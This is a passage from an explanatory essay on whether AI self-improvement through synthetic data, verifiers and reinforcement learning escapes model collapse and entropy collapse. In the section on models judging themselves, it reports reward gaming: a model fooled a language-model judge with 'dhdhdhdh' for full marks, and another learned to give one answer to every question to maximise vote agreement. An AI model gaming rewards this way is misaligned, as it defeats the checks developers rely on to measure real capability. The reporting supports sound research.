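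The study does show that the loop can avoid collapse, but the model doesn't stay accurate. By the study's formula, it ends up varying around the truth about as widely as a model fitted to only two outside data points. Jangjoo and colleagues are also more careful than the announcement. They write that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data come from, and that large neural networks work in a very different regime.

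Turgeman and Tirer study a setting where data accumulate and each new batch mixes real and synthetic numbers that the model can't tell apart. They prove that with any fixed share of fresh real data, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves as fast as it would with only real data. Above half, it improves more slowly, and at a very high synthetic share it almost stops improving.

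These theorems depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for a wide class of models, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases that collapse arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

A steady supply of real data doesn't fully correct for narrow sampling. Suppose 10% of each new training set is fresh human data, the other 90% comes from the latest bell curve at T = 0.9, and nobody keeps the older data. The variance v then settles where

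v = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · v

which gives about 53% of the original variance. The loop doesn't collapse in Gerstgrasser's sense, but it permanently loses almost half the variance. With half the data fresh, it would keep about 91%.

### What happens when a model studies a book?

In these loops, a model writes more of what it already writes. Karpathy's example was different because the model had a book to think about. Yang, Band and colleagues tested a similar case in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024). They wanted Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to learn the contents of 265 articles and stories (about 1.3 million tokens) well enough to answer multiple-choice questions about them without access to the texts.

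Training on the texts themselves didn't help. The model answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before and about 38% after. Training on paraphrases raised the score to about 43%, but adding more paraphrases helped little, much like the ten identical reflections Karpathy describes.

The researchers then used a method called EntiGraph, which lists the people, places and ideas in a text, picks two or three at a time, and asks a language model to discuss how they relate in that text. A book with 100 such entities has 4,950 pairs, so the variety comes from the prompts. The score rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text and reached 56.2% at 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. Reflection on the same material can therefore keep improving the score, at least for a while, though each further gain takes several times as much text as the last.

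But GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, wrote all of this text, so Llama may have gained from GPT-4's understanding as well as from the books. The experiment shows that varied synthetic text works better than repetitive text, but it doesn't show that a model can improve itself.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its own study notes, using a method they call SEAL. The model reads a short passage, writes down what follows from it, trains on the passage and the notes, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. It scored 32.7% before training on the passage and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and notes from the stronger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%.

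The researchers then trained Qwen to write better notes by rewarding those that led to more correct answers. After two rounds, its own notes brought the score to 47.0%, slightly above the score with GPT-4.1's notes. The reward depended on questions with known answers, so this last gain did not come from the model alone.

The rise from 33.5% to 39.7% needed no such reward, and it shows that a model can learn from its own output. The calculation in which training on its own samples leaves a model unchanged doesn't apply here, because Qwen wrote the notes with the passage in its context and then learned to produce them without it. The new information came from the passage, and the notes made it easier to learn.

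The model in SEAL still got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it trained on its notes about later ones. This is forgetting rather than a loss of variety, but it is another way that long training on its own notes can harm a model.

### What would a lab do differently?

A lab that generates its own training data knows which text is synthetic, so it can limit the synthetic share, keep its human text and remove a bad batch later. That is much harder with text from the web, where nobody can reliably tell what a model wrote. Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" use of model output, and they expect that text written before language models became common will grow more valuable. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading labs have already collected that older text.

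*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse as generally irreversible. That may be true of a damaged model with nothing else to learn from, but a lab can go back to the previous model and its data. So the experiments that replace real data with model output are weak evidence that a careful lab's models would gradually degrade. They are more relevant to a system that trains on its own samples with no outside input, where Karpathy's warning is best supported.

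Careful labs could still lose rare content without noticing. The experiments that repeatedly trained language models on generated text used models of at most 125 million parameters and judged them mainly by average error. EntiGraph and SEAL used larger models, but tested whether the models had learned particular texts, not whether their writing had become less varied. To detect the loss, a lab would have to test each generation of a model separately on obscure facts and unusual kinds of writing, because a model can lose a great deal of both before its average score changes much.

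## Can checked answers and reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

In the SEAL experiment, a model wrote better study notes once the researchers rewarded notes that led to correct answers. Rewards like these are the strongest reply to Karpathy's objection. A model's samples may be narrow, but something outside the model can sort the good ones from the bad, which adds new information. Researchers call this sorter a verifier, and it can be a proof checker, a program's tests, a person or another model.

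### What a verifier adds

When a model trains on its own unsorted samples, the average push on its parameters is zero. Now let r(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts sample x and 0 if it rejects it. Training only on accepted samples gives an average push of

Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) r(x) = ∇ P(accepted)

which is the direction that raises the chance of an accepted answer fastest. The model still writes every word, but the verifier decides which words it learns from.

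Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it finds about three correct solutions on average and has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of finding at least one. If training follows the same formula as preference training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.5, the odds of success rise by a factor of e², and the success rate goes from 5% to 28%. The model then solves the problem in about 18 of its next 64 attempts.

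A model that never succeeds produces nothing to train on. Karpathy ran into this at OpenAI, on an early project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that the rewards were too sparse for an agent that was stumbling around. Developers now start with a language model when they train such agents, and it succeeds often enough to learn.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested verification on a task with exact answers. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5-by-5 matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the truth 20% of the time. The model could produce good answers but could not pick them out. When it generated 50 candidates per problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth 60% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was that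 close only 19% of the time.

A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, performed worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

How good does a verifier have to be? For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if

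(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ

where p is the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In other words, right answers must outnumber wrong ones in what gets through. For the model that succeeds 5% of the time, even a verifier that accepts every right answer can let through only about 5% of the wrong ones. The matrix task was more forgiving. A verifier that passed roughly half of the wrong answers was enough to match the original model, perhaps because many wrong answers were nearly right.

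A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries and the more capable Llama 3 selected which to keep, the result was about as good as selecting at random. Keeping the summaries to which Llama 2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the new articles it was summarising. The best method was to keep the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on the top eighth by this measure produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries, but this method requires already having those human summaries.

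### What happens after many rounds?

A self-improvement loop has to filter its synthetic data many times. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated filtering draws a model towards the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer that the verifier's standard is built around, which differs from the truth if the verifier is biased.

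For example, suppose the true value of something is 10, the model starts at 9, and the verifier's standard centres on 10.3. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model reaches 10.03 after seven rounds. It then moves away from the truth and settles at 10.3. A lab that looked only at the first few rounds would see steady improvement.

In one of their experiments, a generator of handwritten digits started with only 500 real images. Each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the generator's error score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded badly. So filtering can prevent model collapse, but the improvement came from information in real images that the generator had never seen, which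 reached it through the verifier's choices.

Progress also levelled off, partly because the verifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate. A quality check can reduce variety even when it improves the average output.

### Why reinforcement learning loses variety

The main use of verifiers in language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the attempts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show how this leads to entropy collapse. Under the simplest method, a plain policy gradient, one step of training changes the score z of answer y by

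Δz(y) = η · π(y) · A(y)

Here η is the step size, π(y) is the answer's current probability, and A(y) is its advantage (how far its reward is above the average). An answer's probability is proportional to eᶻ, so a higher score makes it more likely.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, a different correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the score of the more common one rises four times as fast. If training continues in tiny steps until only about 1% of answers are wrong, the common answer reaches 96% and the rarer one falls to 3%, even though the verifier accepted it every time. Entropy falls from 1.4 bits to 0.3, counting all wrong answers as a single outcome.

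Checking doesn't have to cause this. If the model just imitates a sample of accepted answers, those answers keep their 4-to-1 ratio and end up near 80% and 20%. Natural policy gradient, which removes the factor π(y), also preserves the ratio, but labs rarely use it because it takes too much computation. Real models share parameters between answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Across 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply early in training while accuracy rose. The first third of training accounted for 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain. The two were related by

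R = −a · eᴴ + b

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token (using natural logarithms), and a and b depend on the model and data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at 0.1, and it could never exceed b − a, or 50%. For one family of models, the team used the first 36 steps to predict the final accuracy to within about 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding.

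That ceiling would be a serious problem for a self-improvement loop, but it applies to training without any attempt to keep entropy up. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship isn't universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models and data.

Karpathy guessed in October 2025 that rewarding entropy directly doesn't work so well. Cui and colleagues had already tested this. Small bonuses had almost no effect, a larger one made entropy explode, and an intermediate one kept entropy stable but did not outperform the alternatives.

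More selective methods worked better. A tiny fraction of tokens, mostly ones that are likely and well rewarded, causes much of the collapse. The team's Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. With KL-Cov, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 16.2% to 30.8%.

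*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage instead. It found that entropy was high at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model corrected itself. A model that loses entropy at those points could lose more than a few alternative phrasings. Another drawback is poor calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when models had more severe entropy collapse, their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

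None of this eliminates the problem. The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Clip-Cov, although it reports that the method slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In one run, an early improvement was followed by a collapse in the length of the model's responses. Another run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy but its accuracy fluctuated, so a model can stay varied without exploring anything useful.

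### Does the model learn anything new?

An average score can hide a loss of variety. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for this loss using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

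Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. On one maths benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than the trained version at 128 attempts.

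Lucky guesses don't seem to explain why the base model solves more problems than the trained model at large k. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school maths problems that it solved, and passing a full set of program tests by luck is nearly impossible. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the gap. It still solved fewer problems at large k when the researchers raised its temperature to match the base model's entropy. Distillation from a stronger model expanded what a model could solve, which supports Karpathy's positive view of distillation.

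The trained model is plainly better for someone who wants one good answer. The base model's wider range is useful only if something can pick out the one correct attempt in 256. But a self-improvement loop has such a verifier, and the loop can't learn from a problem whose success rate has dropped to zero. Karouzos and colleagues similarly argue that lost diversity undermines any method that depends on drawing varied samples.

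Nvidia researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on maths, coding, science and logic puzzles, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model that they periodically updated. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths problems, the model's range still narrowed, as in Yue's experiments. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

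Reinforcement learning could reach new problems by making each step more reliable. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds once in about 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the success rate becomes 35%. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to solve the whole problem is, for practical purposes, new. The order of problems may matter for the same reason. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

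### What practitioners said in September 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) put these questions to John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. One part of the conversation is titled "Move 37 and entropy collapse", after a famous move AlphaGo played in 2016. AlphaGo's developers estimated that a human would play that move about once in 10,000 times. At that rate, a model sampling 64 answers would find it less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible games, so it didn't have to rely on sampling alone.

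Schulman acknowledged the loss of variety. He observed that models trained by reinforcement learning reuse the same themes and character names in stories, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). Schulman also worried that open models all write like Claude because so many of them learn from its output.

Still, the three were explaining why reinforcement learning had worked better than people expected a year earlier. Millidge attributed much of this to an intermediate stage of training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, which he said gets a model about 80% of the way to its final form. If that is right, training on a lot of model-written text is already normal, and it helps. He added that a model trained by imitation learns to copy every token of an example, important or not, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns only from whether the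 answer was right. O'Neill thought that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, much as in the ten-step example, and that many such jumps average out to smooth progress.

They also described limits on long loops. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates by fine-tuning or distillation, models start to forget general skills. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it preserves more of those skills but adds less new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why labs train new base models.

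### What if the model judges itself?

Two experiments from 2025 show how much the results depend on what checks the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, by a team that overlaps with Yue's, a model invents small programming problems and then solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs the code to check the answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing problems that it solves only some of the time, since it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. It improved at both coding and maths without any human-written problems in this stage of training. Karpathy told Patel that nobody had yet convincingly brought self-play to language models, and this method is close to it.

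*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* replaces the outside check with a vote. The model answers each maths question many times, and training rewards answers that match the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, because the most common answer is often right. With longer training, performance collapsed. The model had learned to give the same answer to every question, which produced perfect agreement. In Yi's terms, the verifier's standard had moved with the model, so nothing tied it to the truth.

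A separate model can serve as the judge, but it can give high scores to bad answers. Karpathy described to Patel a case in which a model training against a language-model judge suddenly began to get perfect scores. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was unlike anything in the judge's training but received full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects the model to find another, because a large neural network has endless inputs that it misjudges.

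Running code is a much harder check to fool, but it covers only what a program can test. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from its own experience. On their view, *Absolute Zero* would learn all it could from a code interpreter and still have far more to learn.

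### What the results of 2026 add

Progress on checkable tasks has been very fast. According to *anaguma's Shortform* on LessWrong, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him of a proof by an internal model. If correct, it shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, METR reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models had reached lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work.

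Models are also getting better at training other models. On PostTrainBench, an AI agent trains a small open model further to try to raise its benchmark scores. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% by August 2026. Taken together, the models trained by the leading agent, Locus, beat the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models it worked on.

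All of these tasks have a fairly clear measure of success. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the improvement came from training with verifiers. But Schulman said that training on verifiable tasks also improves models on less verifiable ones, which nobody had a strong reason to expect.

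The results of 2026 don't establish that reinforcement learning overcomes collapse, because finished models combine too many methods. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, describes how DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on its accepted answers, and then more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V4, from April 2026, combined more than ten specialist models into one. If such a system produces a successful proof, the success could come from a better base model, synthetic reasoning, distillation, reinforcement learning or more attempts.

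The OpenAI model's result could also have drawn on human work. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent a year on the Navier–Stokes problem with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had put their drafts into Codex. When OpenAI's researchers told Buckmaster about their model's work, he asked whether they had trained it on those sessions.
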